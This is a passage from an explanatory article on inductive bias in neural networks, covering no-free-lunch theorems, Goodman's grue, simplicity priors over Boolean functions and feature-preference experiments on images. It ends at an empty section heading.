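# Inductive bias in neural networks when training data admit several rules

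## Why training data never single out one rule

Inductive bias is anything other than a task's training data that makes a learning system generalise one way rather than another. Every learning system has some, because a finite set of examples always fits more than one rule, and rules that give the same outputs on those examples can give different outputs on all other inputs. Engineers supply the examples for neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, but do not write the rule. They can therefore find out which rule a network has learned only by testing it on inputs where the possible rules give different outputs.

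Suppose someone trains a network to sort pictures into two classes. Every picture in class A shows a red circle, and every picture in class B shows a blue square. Sorting by color and sorting by shape both fit these pictures perfectly. The trained network sorts them all correctly and is then shown a red square. It answers A if it has learned to sort by color and B if it has learned to sort by shape.

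| | Circle | Square |
|---|---|---|
| **Red** | Training data: class A | Test: colour rule gives A, shape rule gives B |
| **Blue** | Test: colour rule gives B, shape rule gives A | Training data: class B |

Colour and shape are *features*, properties of an input that a network can use to predict the label. The two training cells form an *ambiguous training set*, meaning that two or more named rules fit it equally well. The other two cells are the *disambiguating test*, held-out inputs on which the competing rules give different answers.

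Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, took this grid from cognitive psychology and used it to measure how far a network leans towards one feature. They call training on the two diagonal cells "cue conflict". Their score is the share of held-out items the network classifies by that feature, minus one half, so 0 means no leaning and 0.5 or −0.5 means a complete one.

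Training on three of the four combinations of colour and shape still doesn't single out one rule. Adding blue circles labelled B eliminates the shape rule, since circles now appear in both classes. But "A if red" and "A only if red and a circle" both still fit, and they disagree about the red square. To distinguish them, Dasgupta and colleagues compared this condition with one in which the learner sees only circles, with red ones in class A and blue ones in class B. A learner that uses only colour treats the red square the same way in both conditions. A learner that relies on overall resemblance does worse after seeing blue squares, because the red square has the same shape. On a simple task with points in a plane, a linear model showed no difference between the conditions, while a Gaussian process, which predicts from similarity to stored examples, showed a large one. Neural networks fell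 in between, and larger networks behaved more like the Gaussian process.

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. It passes an input, such as the pixel values of a picture, through layers of simple arithmetic to produce an output. The *architecture* is the fixed plan of those layers. Training usually starts from random weights and uses a *loss*, a number that grows as the outputs move away from the correct labels. *Gradient descent* calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. The *optimiser* is the specific method for calculating the shifts. The *seed* is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. In the basic set-up, the loss depends only on the network's outputs for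 the training pictures, so two networks that give the same outputs for those pictures have the same loss, even if they treat red squares differently.

### Counting the rules that fit

When there are few possible inputs, we can count the rules that fit the training data. If each object has three yes-or-no features, say colour, shape and size, there are 2³ = 8 possible objects and 2⁸ = 256 rules that assign 0 or 1 to each of them. If the training set contains four of the eight objects, a rule that fits must match those four labels but can assign either value to each of the other four objects, so 2⁴ = 16 rules fit. For any unseen object, eight of these rules assign 1 and eight assign 0. More data reduce the number of rules that fit, but the remaining rules still split evenly on each unseen object. With seven objects in the training set, two rules remain, and they assign different values to the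 eighth object.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) state in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that with *n* possible inputs, *k* possible labels and *m* inputs already seen, exactly *k*^(*n*−*m*) functions fit the data. For any unseen input, exactly *k*^(*n*−*m*−1) of those functions output each of the *k* labels.

Their worked example uses whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps around like a clock with 19 hours. The data are *f*(4) = 4, *f*(8) = 8 and *f*(11) = 11. These three observations fit 19¹⁶ functions, about 288 quintillion, and equal numbers of those functions give each of the 19 possible values of *f*(0). Most people would guess that *f*(0) is 0, from the rule *f*(*x*) = *x*. Another function that fits is *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11). Its extra term is zero at each observed point, but it gives *f*(0) = 9.

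Restricting the choice to a small class of rules does not necessarily exclude the second function, even though it is tailor-made. Statistical learning theory favors small classes because a rule from a small class that fits the training data will probably fit new data about as well. The straight lines *a*₁*x* + *a*₀ form such a class, with 19² = 361 members. But the cubics *x*³ − 4*x*² + *a*₁*x* + *a*₀ form a class of the same size, which includes the tailor-made function. Using a small class reduces the risk of fitting the training data by luck, but the size of a class does not show whether it contains the true rule.

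### Why a neutral starting point learns nothing

A learner must favor some functions over others to learn anything about unseen inputs. Suppose it instead starts with a uniform *prior over functions*, meaning that it considers all functions equally likely before seeing any data. Bayes' rule then removes the functions that the data contradict and leaves the others equally likely. With *k* possible labels and *n* possible inputs, *m* of them in the training data, the probability of any given label on an unseen input is *k*^(*n*−*m*−1) / *k*^(*n*−*m*) = 1/*k*, the same as before training. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the example that, under a uniform prior, a thousand years of blue skies leave green as likely as blue tomorrow.

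Results of this kind are called *no free lunch* theorems. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved the best-known versions for learning from labelled examples in the 1990s. To see how they work in the case of three features, we can score any learner's predictions for the four unseen objects against each of the 16 functions that might be true. The learner gets all four right under one function, three right under four functions, two under six, one under four, and none under the last. The average is two out of four, whatever the learner predicts.

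Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) dispute this conclusion because of how the average is taken. Weighting every possible labelling equally is itself an assumption that seen cases carry no information about unseen ones, and so that learning is impossible. Wolpert replied that anyone who thinks the world is more favourable to learning must justify that belief. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that he must equally justify the uniform weighting. They keep a weaker claim, which needs no weighting, that any learner that goes from data alone to predictions does badly in some situation where another learner does well.

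That weaker statement is enough to make inductive bias unavoidable, and it seems the right one to keep. It also shifts attention to the match between learner and problem. Wolpert's later *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses this match as an inner product, a sum over all target functions that is large when the learner implicitly gives high weight to the functions that actually occur. How much the theorem matters in practice therefore depends on what real problems are like, as *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) also argues.

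A learner could get its bias from experience with earlier problems only if it already had some bias about how problems resemble one another. Ebtekar and colleagues show this by applying the same count to whole functions instead of labels. However many past problems a learner has seen in full, every function remains equally represented among the possibilities for the next. In their evolutionary version, each creature in an infinite population is hard-wired with one function on the 19 numbers, and only those that answer correctly on each day's input survive. If the population starts out spread evenly over all functions, the survivors of the first three days do no better than chance on the fourth.

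### Goodman's "grue"

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the same difficulty in the 1950s as the "new riddle of induction", using what is now the classic example of a rule that switches. An object is *grue* if someone examines it before some future time *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. Until *t*, every emerald on record is both green and grue, so the same evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two rules give different predictions for the first emerald that anyone examines afterwards. Which words need a date in their definition depends on the language one starts from, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains, so the date in the definition of grue is not enough to rule it out. If *bleen* means the reverse of grue, blue before *t* and green otherwise, then a speaker whose basic words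 are "grue" and "bleen" needs a date to define "green": an object is green if someone examines it before *t* and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen. Goodman's own answer was that people project "green" rather than "grue" because they have used it in many more past predictions, which he called *entrenchment*. That describes a bias without showing it to be correct, and philosophers still propose alternatives, including the one in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025).

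Appeals to simplicity face a similar problem. If the simplest rule is the one with the shortest description, then which rule is simplest depends on the description language. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any prior can be presented as a preference for simplicity, since one can always devise a code that gives the shortest descriptions to whatever the prior favours. The claim that networks have a *simplicity bias*, a tendency to learn a simple rule when a more complex one fits the data equally well, therefore has little content without a stated measure of simplicity.

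### What the bias is made of

The standard definition of inductive bias comes from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 described it as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than "strict consistency with the ...". Gordon and desJardins quote and broaden this definition in a survey of bias in machine learning. The definition is deliberately loose, and for a neural network it includes the architecture, starting weights, optimiser, loss and any earlier training.

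Changing a network's architecture while keeping its training data can change what it does on new inputs. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the fixed mathematical functions in the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, with curves tuned to a task. They then froze the curves and trained fresh networks from scratch. On some tasks, such as nested arithmetic, the standard transformer fitted its training data perfectly but still made errors on test data, and the altered one fixed this. In a later study of language models, *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that even two stock versions of one such function differed, with one doing better on ordinary text and computer code and the other on mathematics.

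How much a network's starting weights affect what it learns depends on the rest of the training procedure. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained one image-recognition network on the same photographs, varying the size of the random starting weights. With plain stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small batch of examples, every setting reached more than 99.5% accuracy on the training data. Accuracy on new photographs ranged from 85.0% with the smallest starting weights to 58.6% with the largest, and much longer training left the gap essentially unchanged. When they switched to Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, the gap shrank to 4.3 percentage points. Das and colleagues had chosen a low step size to expose the effect, and a well-tuned version of the plain method removed it.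 *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) also reports weak but detectable traces of a particular random seed in language models after training.

Researchers often say that the architecture determines which functions a network can compute and the optimiser selects one of them; *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026), on image-generating models, describes it this way. For example, suppose a network predicts a number as a weighted sum of two features, and we train it on one example with feature values 2 and 1 and the correct answer 2. The weights (1, 0) fit exactly, and so do (0.8, 0.4). Of all the pairs that fit, the first has the smallest sum of absolute values and the second has the smallest sum of squares. On a new input with feature values 0 and 1, the first pair predicts 0 and the second predicts 0.4.

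In diagonal linear networks, where each coefficient comes from products of weights, gradient descent can reach different fits to the same training data depending on the size of the starting weights, even though the set of functions the network can compute stays the same. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* that very small starting weights lead to the fit whose coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to use few features, while large ones lead to the fit whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares.

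Earlier training also influences which solution a network reaches. Many current systems are trained first on a large general corpus (*pretraining*) and then on a smaller set for a particular purpose (*fine-tuning*). For diagonal linear networks, Anguita and colleagues derived the solution that fine-tuning reaches. It again minimises a penalty among all the solutions that fit, but the penalty for using a feature can now depend on how heavily the network relied on that feature after pretraining, with a lower penalty for features already in use. For some sizes of the starting weights this dependence disappears, and the pretraining task does not affect the fine-tuned solution.

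Pretraining data therefore count as part of the inductive bias relative to a fine-tuning task. In *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, Mueller and Linzen (2023) explicitly include representations from earlier training in the inductive bias, alongside the architecture. In the red square example, the network might have been pretrained on photographs in which colour was a good guide to the category. If it then answers A after fine-tuning on red circles and blue squares, the fine-tuning pictures cannot explain that answer, because they fit the shape rule equally well, but the photographs might. Whether a learned rule "comes from the data" depends on which data are meant.

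## Boolean functions, where every consistent rule can be counted

A Boolean function takes a fixed number of yes-or-no inputs and gives a yes-or-no output. The 256 rules for sorting objects by colour, shape and size were Boolean functions of three inputs. Seven inputs have 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions, about 3 × 10³⁸. These are too many to list, but each can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones, one output for each combination in a fixed order, and a small network can compute almost any of them. A training set with the correct outputs for 64 of the combinations leaves 2⁶⁴ functions that fit, about 2 × 10¹⁹.

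### How often random weights give each function

A network with random weights already computes some function before training starts. The *prior over functions*, written *P*(*f*), is the probability that it computes the function *f*:

*P*(*f*) = ∫ **1**[*N*(*θ*) = *f*] *p*(*θ*) d*θ*

Here *θ* is the list of weights, *p*(*θ*) is the distribution they are drawn from, and *N*(*θ*) is the function the network computes with them. The term **1**[*N*(*θ*) = *f*] equals 1 when that function is *f* and 0 otherwise, so the integral is the total probability of the weight settings that give *f*. In the no-free-lunch argument, every function had the same prior probability, but a real network's prior could be quite different because many weight settings can give the same function.

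Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, estimated *P*(*f*) by sampling. They took a network with seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one output, drew its weights at random up to 10¹⁰ times, and counted how often each function came up. The units were *ReLUs*, which pass on a positive sum unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Some functions came up repeatedly, whereas ten billion draws from a uniform prior would almost certainly give ten billion different functions. The frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, in which probability is inversely proportional to rank. Under this law, the most common function here has a probability of about 1 in 89. Changing the distribution of the weights made very little difference. Valle Pérez and colleagues extrapolated the law to all 2¹²⁸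 functions and estimated that *P*(*f*) varies over 39 orders of magnitude, though the sample is too small to show how rare the unseen functions are.

### A ceiling that falls with complexity

The frequent functions had regular output strings. *Kolmogorov complexity*, *K*(*f*), makes "regular" precise: it is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints the string. A program that prints 128 zeros can be very short, while a program for a patternless string has to contain more or less the whole string. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the prior stays below a ceiling that falls exponentially with an estimate of this complexity:

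*P*(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*aK*(*f*) + *b*)

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the network but not on the function. If *a* = 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the upper bound.

The ceiling follows from a fact about codes. A good code can give an item with probability *p* a name about log₂(1/*p*) bits long, so frequent items get short names. Anyone who knows the architecture and the distribution of the weights can work out such a code for the network's functions, and both take few bits to describe. A function without a short description therefore cannot come up often.

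This argument does not prove that a network's prior is biased, since a uniform prior also stays below the ceiling. It also does not guarantee that simple functions are common. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) reports simple outputs with low probability in essentially every system it covers, and explains that a system can be biased against a particular pattern, however simple.

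No algorithm can compute *K* for every string, so researchers use stand-ins, here mainly *Lempel–Ziv complexity*, which comes from a file-compression method. It divides the string, starting from one end, into "words", each ending as soon as it differs from every earlier stretch, so a repetitive string has few words. Valle Pérez and colleagues average the word counts from both directions and multiply by log₂ of the string's length (7 for a string of 128 symbols).

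Valle Pérez and colleagues also measured complexity by the number of operations in a short logical expression for the function, and by measures of *sensitivity*, which is how often the output changes when one input flips. These correlated with *P*(*f*) too. Entropy is a cruder measure because it depends only on the proportion of zeros and ones. For example, the string 101010… has an obvious pattern and low Lempel–Ziv complexity, but the highest possible entropy. The researchers leave open which measure best captures the regularities of real problems.

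The number of functions grows exponentially with complexity, which can offset even an exponentially falling prior. About 2^*K* functions have complexity *K*, because there are 2^*K* strings of *K* bits that could describe them. If each has a prior probability proportional to 2^(−*K*), the total probability of functions of complexity *K* is proportional to 2^*K* × 2^(−*K*) = 1, the same at every level of complexity. If the prior falls slightly more slowly, as 2^(−0.9*K*), the product becomes 2^(0.1*K*), and functions of complexity 110 are together about a thousand times as likely as functions of complexity 10.

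### From the prior to the trained network

Even if random networks have a simplicity bias, some other property could be what makes trained networks generalise well. To test this, Mingard, Rees and colleagues varied the bias and checked whether generalisation changed with it (*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, 2025). Their network had seven inputs and ten layers of 40 units. Instead of ReLUs, it used *tanh*, which squashes any sum into the range from −1 to 1.

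In tanh networks, the prior depends strongly on the spread of the random starting weights. Similar inputs stay similar as they pass through the layers when the spread is small (the *ordered* regime), but small differences between them grow when it is large (the *chaotic* regime), and flipping one input can then change the output as easily as flipping several. Mingard and colleagues drew 10⁸ sets of weights at each of several spreads between 1 and 8. At a spread of 1, the prior resembled that of ReLU networks, and every level of complexity was about equally likely.

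At a spread of 8, nearly all the probability lay on complex functions, even though the prior was still far from uniform. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one. But the average probability is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so each of the simplest functions had a probability of only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, and the complex functions vastly outnumbered them. In the 2023 preprint of the same paper, Mingard and colleagues prove that the prior becomes exactly uniform in the fully chaotic limit, so a learner with that prior learns nothing about unseen inputs.

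Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, networks with a spread of 1 made far fewer errors than those with a spread of 8. The gap narrowed as targets became more complex, and both did badly on very complex ones. For three targets, they trained 1,000 networks at each spread from different starting weights. At a spread of 1, the most commonly learned function was typically simpler than the target, while at a spread of 8 the learned functions were typically more complex than the target.

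They also tested the old worry that a learner able to compute very complicated functions will overfit. Using 100 training examples, they discarded every learned function above a complexity limit, then raised the limit step by step. The error grew steadily for a learner that picks at random among the functions that fit the training data. For networks with a spread of 1, it hardly changed once the limit passed the complexity of the target, because these networks rarely learned very complicated functions.

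#### Predicting what training finds

To predict which functions training would find, Mingard and colleagues treated the network as a Bayesian learner that starts from *P*(*f*). The *likelihood* of the training set *S* under a function is 1 if the function fits every example and 0 if it does not. For a function that fits, Bayes' rule then gives the *posterior* probability

*P*(*f* | *S*) = *P*(*f*) / *P*(*S*)

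where *P*(*S*) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. The data remove functions, and the prior alone decides the relative probabilities of those that remain. *P*(*S*) is also the chance that a random draw of weights fits the data without any training. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) points out that this chance can be appreciable when the target is simple.

The next step is to average over many training sets of the same size *m*. Let *ε*(*f*) be the fraction of all 128 inputs on which *f* disagrees with the target. The function then fits *m* randomly chosen examples with a probability of about (1 − *ε*(*f*))^*m*. If it is wrong on a tenth of the inputs, it fits 16 examples with probability 0.19 and 64 examples with probability 0.001. Nobody can do this calculation for 10³⁸ functions, so Mingard and colleagues grouped functions by their Lempel–Ziv complexity:

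*P*(*K* | *S*) ∝ *P*(*K*) × average of (1 − *ε*)^*m*

They averaged over the five functions closest to the target among those they had found at complexity *K*, since functions further away almost never fit. Using one function or 50 instead of five made little difference.

The predicted distributions matched the main trends in the complexity of the functions that trained networks learned, for simple and complex targets, small and large training sets, and both spreads. This is better evidence than the drop in accuracy, which could have had another cause because a larger spread changes the whole course of training as well as the prior. The prediction uses the same likelihood term for both spreads, so only the prior differs.

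The agreement is between distributions over complexity, not over individual functions, and the calculation requires knowing the target function. Training also used a slightly unusual version of stochastic gradient descent, which returns more often to examples the network has recently got wrong. Valle Pérez and colleagues had introduced it because the ordinary version often failed to fit all the training data. Mingard and colleagues claim only to explain why networks with so many weights generalise at all, and they expect gradient descent to add useful biases of its own.

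A similar pattern appeared on two standard image sets, handwritten digits and small colour photographs. Larger spreads and more layers led to more errors on new images, and on the digits a larger spread also made random networks compute more complex functions. The networks were too large for the likelihood to be calculated, so the posterior prediction remains untested on these image sets.

*Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025) reports that priors follow Zipf's law across a wide range of architectures and datasets. The thesis also argues that efficient learning requires a prior of this shape, because one that falls more slowly with rank leaves an error that does not vanish, and one that falls faster underfits many targets.

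### Small networks as logical formulas

Lempel–Ziv complexity has no obvious connection with how a network computes. In *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025) studied a two-layer network whose weights can be read as a logical formula, which allows a more natural measure of complexity. The formula is in *disjunctive normal form*, which is a list of clauses joined by "or", where each clause joins inputs or their negations by "and". For instance, "exactly one of *x*₁ and *x*₂ is on" becomes "(*x*₁ and not *x*₂) or (*x*₂ and not *x*₁)". The length of a formula is the number of inputs in it, counting repeats, so this one has length 4.

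Each hidden unit represents one clause. Its weight from an input is 1 if the clause contains that input, −1 if it contains the negation, and 0 if it contains neither. The unit also adds a constant equal to 1 minus the number of its weights that are 1. For the clause "*x*₁ and not *x*₂", the constant is 0 and the sum is *x*₁ − *x*₂. This equals 1 when *x*₁ is on and *x*₂ is off, and is zero or negative otherwise, so the ReLU outputs 1 exactly when the clause is true. The output unit then computes whether any clause is true, and it can reverse the answer. Each non-zero first-layer weight corresponds to one mention of an input, so the length of the shortest formula for *f*, written *K*_DNF(*f*), is the smallest number of non-zero first-layer weights with which the network can compute *f*.

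There are 65,536 Boolean functions of four inputs, and 10⁸ random draws of the network's weights produced all but 631 of them. According to Mingard's thesis, functions with short formulas were generally far more common. But *parity* functions, which are true when an odd number of the chosen inputs are on, were much rarer than other functions with formulas of the same length. Parity of *k* inputs needs a formula of length *k* × 2^(*k*−1), which is 4 for two inputs, 32 for four and 448 for seven.

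*Weight decay*, a common addition to training that penalises large weights, penalises long formulas in this network. It multiplies the posterior probability of each fitting function by roughly e^(−*λK*_DNF(*f*)), where *λ* is the strength of the penalty. With *λ* = 0.01, a formula that is longer by 100 has its probability multiplied by a further 0.37. Weight decay therefore strengthens a simplicity bias that the network already has without it.

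Mingard tested this on parity functions, using a network with seven inputs trained by random search instead of gradient descent. Without weight decay, the network eventually learned parities of up to four inputs but never did better than chance on parities of six or seven. With weight decay, it learned the easier parities much better, and for parity of four inputs its weights encoded exactly the eight clauses of the shortest formula.

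Weight decay did not help networks generalize on the parity of seven inputs, and more training data even lowered accuracy on unseen examples. A likely reason is that flipping any single input reverses the output, so the examples most similar to an unseen one all have the opposite label. Parity also has no simpler correlations to learn from, since even six of the seven inputs together give no information about the output. *Sometimes less is more* (2026), reviewing earlier theory, identifies this lack of simpler correlations as the main obstacle for gradient descent. It also cites work on transformers whose simplicity bias is so extreme that one can construct noisy datasets from which they fail to learn.

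*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) extends the link between small weights and short descriptions from logical formulas to computer programs. The result concerns the smallest weights that can produce the required output, which training may not find.

### When an input never varies in training

The experiments so far drew training examples at random from all possible inputs. In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) instead left out a whole region of inputs and asked what networks do there. They write each bit as 1 for "on" or −1 for "off", so the product of two bits is 1 when they agree and −1 when they differ. Suppose the target is *x*₁·*x*₂, but *x*₂ equals 1 in every training example. The simpler rule *x*₁ then fits the training data just as well.

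| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Seen in training? | *x*₁·*x*₂ | *x*₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | Yes | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | No | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | No | 1 | −1 |

Abbe and colleagues measure simplicity by *degree*. Every function of Boolean inputs equals exactly one sum of products of inputs, each with a coefficient, and the degree of a product is the number of inputs in it. The *minimum-degree rule* picks the function that fits the training data with the smallest sum of squared coefficients on its highest-degree products. It breaks ties by comparing the next degree down, and so on.

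In the example, a function that fits can differ from *x*₁ only when *x*₂ is −1. It must therefore have the form *x*₁ + (1 − *x*₂)(*p* + *qx*₁), because 1 − *x*₂ is zero throughout training. Multiplying out gives

*p* + (1 + *q*)*x*₁ − *px*₂ − *qx*₁*x*₂

The only product of degree two has the coefficient −*q*, so the minimum-degree rule sets *q* to 0. This leaves *p* + *x*₁ − *px*₂, whose squared degree-one coefficients add up to 1 + *p*². That sum is smallest when *p* is 0, so the rule picks *x*₁. A network that follows the rule therefore gets *x*₁·*x*₂ wrong on every input it has not seen.

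How firmly Abbe and colleagues can say that networks follow this rule depends on the network:

| Network | Minimum-degree bias |
|---|---|
| Random features model | Proved |
| Diagonal linear network | Proved for linear targets with one constant input |
| Two-layer linear network | Proved for linear targets with one constant input |
| Deeper fully connected linear networks | Conjectured, with supporting experiments |
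| Encoder-only transformer | Observed |
| Ordinary network with four hidden layers | Observed in a weaker form |
| Very wide two-layer "mean-field" network | Observed in a weaker form |

Only the proof for the *random features model* covers the choice between *x*₁·*x*₂ and *x*₁. In this model the hidden weights keep their random starting values, and training adjusts only the output weights. The random hidden units correlate so weakly with a product of *k* of the *d* inputs that, to reproduce it, the squared size of the output weights must grow at least in proportion to *d*^*k*. Among the solutions that fit the training data, gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest output weights, so it avoids high-degree products where the data allow. The proof assumes that the target depends on only a few inputs and that *d* and the number of hidden units grow very large. It also requires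 a suitable activation function. The bias is weaker with ReLUs, and with squaring there is no preference for degree one over degree two.

A linear network cannot compute *x*₁·*x*₂. The theorems about linear networks concern choices such as the one between *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *x*₁ + 1, which also agree whenever *x*₂ is 1. When the starting weights are very small, the constant in the final layer fits the "+ 1" before the other weights grow, and the trained network's output barely depends on *x*₂.

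The evidence for transformers is experimental. Abbe and colleagues trained an encoder-only transformer, which reads the whole input at once, on three targets with 15 inputs each, and repeated each experiment ten times. One target was again a product of two inputs, and the training data lacked only the cases in which both were −1. The minimum-degree solution is then *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1, which gives −3 in the missing cases, although the target is always 1 or −1. The transformer learned something very close to this solution. Another target stayed the same when all 15 inputs moved one place round a circle. The transformer still learned the minimum-degree solution, which lacked this symmetry. The bias toward minimum-degree solutions sometimes weakened when the target depended on many inputs, or when each position could attend only to earlier ones, as in most language models.

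The same bias could explain why networks trained on short problems often fail on longer ones. If a network is trained on parity using only examples with at most *r* inputs at −1, some function of degree *r* or less fits them all, and a network with this bias learns that function instead of parity.

### People sorting bees

People also start with simple Boolean rules. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From simple to complex*, asked 87 people to sort pictures of bees into good and bad. The bees differed in wing length, body pattern and number of legs, which made eight kinds. A rule using only one feature did better than chance but got some bees wrong. Each person saw each kind 48 times, with feedback. Rubruck and colleagues also trained a network with 20 hidden units on the same rules 1,000 times.

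People and networks both learned the bees that fitted a one-feature rule sooner than the exceptions. Rubruck and colleagues also inferred, with a statistical model, which rule each person was using on each trial, and calculated that rule's sensitivity. Sensitivity rose as people learned, as it did in the networks.

The training covered all eight bees, so only one rule fitted the full data. This part of the study therefore examines the order of learning, not the choice between rules that fit equally well. A further test required people to go beyond what they had seen by hiding one feature of each bee and giving no feedback. It included 20 people who had mastered a rule that any one of the three features could have approximated at first. Those who had relied more on a feature while learning also relied more on it in this test. The study reports no such test for the networks, so it shows that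 people and networks learn in a similar order but not whether they generalise alike.

### Simple in which language?

These studies measure simplicity by the length of programs, compressed strings or logical formulas, by sensitivity, or by degree. The measures often agree, but they differ widely for the parity of seven inputs. Parity can be written in one line of code, and with inputs of 1 and −1 it is just the product of the inputs. But that product has the highest possible degree, and the shortest formula for parity in disjunctive normal form has length 448. Mingard's network could not learn parity, so for that network, program length is a poor predictor of what it can learn.

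The usual defence of Kolmogorov complexity is the *invariance theorem*, which states that switching between general-purpose programming languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, because one can always add a translator. But *The Relativity of Induction* (Muhlstein, 2020) shows that for any finite set of hypotheses, some language ranks them in any order one chooses, and this remains true after any finite amount of data. Choosing the simplest language doesn't solve the problem, because each language is the simplest when used to describe the others. The constant matters a great deal for functions of seven inputs, because their output strings are only 128 bits long and a translator could easily be longer.

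Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, directs this objection at Mingard, Rees and colleagues. They use Lempel–Ziv complexity as a proxy for Kolmogorov complexity and suggest a link with Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that gives more weight to sequences with shorter programs. Sterkenburg agrees that it is interesting, and possibly significant, if networks have a prior that resembles a popular compression method and suits real data. But he sees no use in calling this prior an approximation to a universal standard of simplicity, because any prior amounts to a preference for simplicity in *some* language, as Ebtekar and colleagues also point out. One still has to ask which kinds of data suit this bias.

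Sterkenburg's objection seems right, but it does not affect the measurements. Researchers can count how often random weights produce each function, and find that networks in the chaotic regime do worse on certain targets, without using a description language. The objection does weaken the further claim that networks generalise well because the world is simple, since "simple" must mean the same thing for the world as for the network.

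Even within one language, program length may be the wrong measure. The essay *Simple versus Short* argues this using *singular learning theory*, a branch of Bayesian statistics that covers models in which many parameter settings behave alike. Its example is a machine that occasionally misreads a symbol of the program it is running. Two programs can have the same length and correct output, but only one may still work after a misreading. More of the slightly faulty versions of that program fit the data, so it receives a higher posterior probability. The essay describes its analysis as preliminary and says nobody yet knows whether neural network training favours error-correcting solutions in this way.

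## Images in which two features predict the same label

With three yes-or-no inputs, one can list all the rules that fit the training data. Nobody can do this for photographs, because even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. Experimenters instead build a training set in which two or more known features each predict the label, then test the network on images in which those features predict different labels or one of them is uninformative. This method reveals preferences only among features chosen in advance, but it works for networks of any size.

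### A digit joined to a photograph

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made images that each combine a handwritten digit from MNIST with a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10. A zero always comes with a car and a one with a truck, so a network can sort the images by digit, by vehicle or by both.

They measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces the boundary between the classes needs when a classifier uses only that feature. This number is hard to determine for photographs of trucks, so they also built artificial data in which it is known. Each artificial example is a list of 50 numbers. The first is positive in one class and negative in the other, so a single threshold separates the classes. Each of the other 49 falls into five bands that alternate between the classes, so separating them takes four thresholds.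 Any one of the 50 numbers is enough to classify every example correctly.

Shah and colleagues tested which numbers a trained network uses by scrambling them, which means replacing a number in each test example with its value from another example drawn at random. The new value looks normal but carries no information about the label. With all 49 banded numbers scrambled at once, the networks still ranked every example of one class above every example of the other. Scrambling the single simple number reduced them to chance. The result was the same with 249 banded numbers.

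Four well-known architectures showed the same pattern on the joined images, and all reached 100% accuracy. Scrambling the photographs left their outputs essentially unchanged, while scrambling the digits shuffled the outputs at random between the classes. The vehicles can still be learned, since GoogLeNet, one of the four, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

That 95.4% could also mean that the networks relied on the digits because they are more reliable for the network, not because they are simpler. A further experiment on the artificial data is evidence against this. Shah and colleagues made the simple number uninformative in 10% of examples, which limited any rule using it alone to 95% accuracy, and gave the other numbers seven bands each. Networks trained without the noisy number reached 100% on test data, but those trained with it reached only 94–95%, and scrambling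 the banded numbers did not lower this. The networks trained with the noisy number got 98–99.9% of their training examples right, which is more than that number allows, so they must have fitted some of the remaining examples in a way that did not carry over to new ones.

Shah and colleagues found this extreme bias with several optimisers, but in later work the choice of optimiser mattered more. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares Adam with plain gradient descent in two-layer ReLU networks. On artificial clusters of points, gradient descent produced a straight boundary, while Adam produced a bent one that was closer to the best possible boundary. Adam also generalised better on several datasets with misleading simple features.

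Muon, a newer optimiser, tends to learn strong and weak features at the same time, whereas stochastic gradient descent learns the strong ones first. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) tests the consequences by adding to MNIST images a pixel that also indicates the class. On test images where only the digit gives the right answer, stochastic gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the stronger feature, and Muon did better when the pixel was bright. However, *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) finds that Muon also learns strong features first when it estimates each step from a small batch of examples. The original experiments therefore show how extreme a simplicity bias can be, but the bias varies with the optimiser and its settings.

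### Four cues in competition

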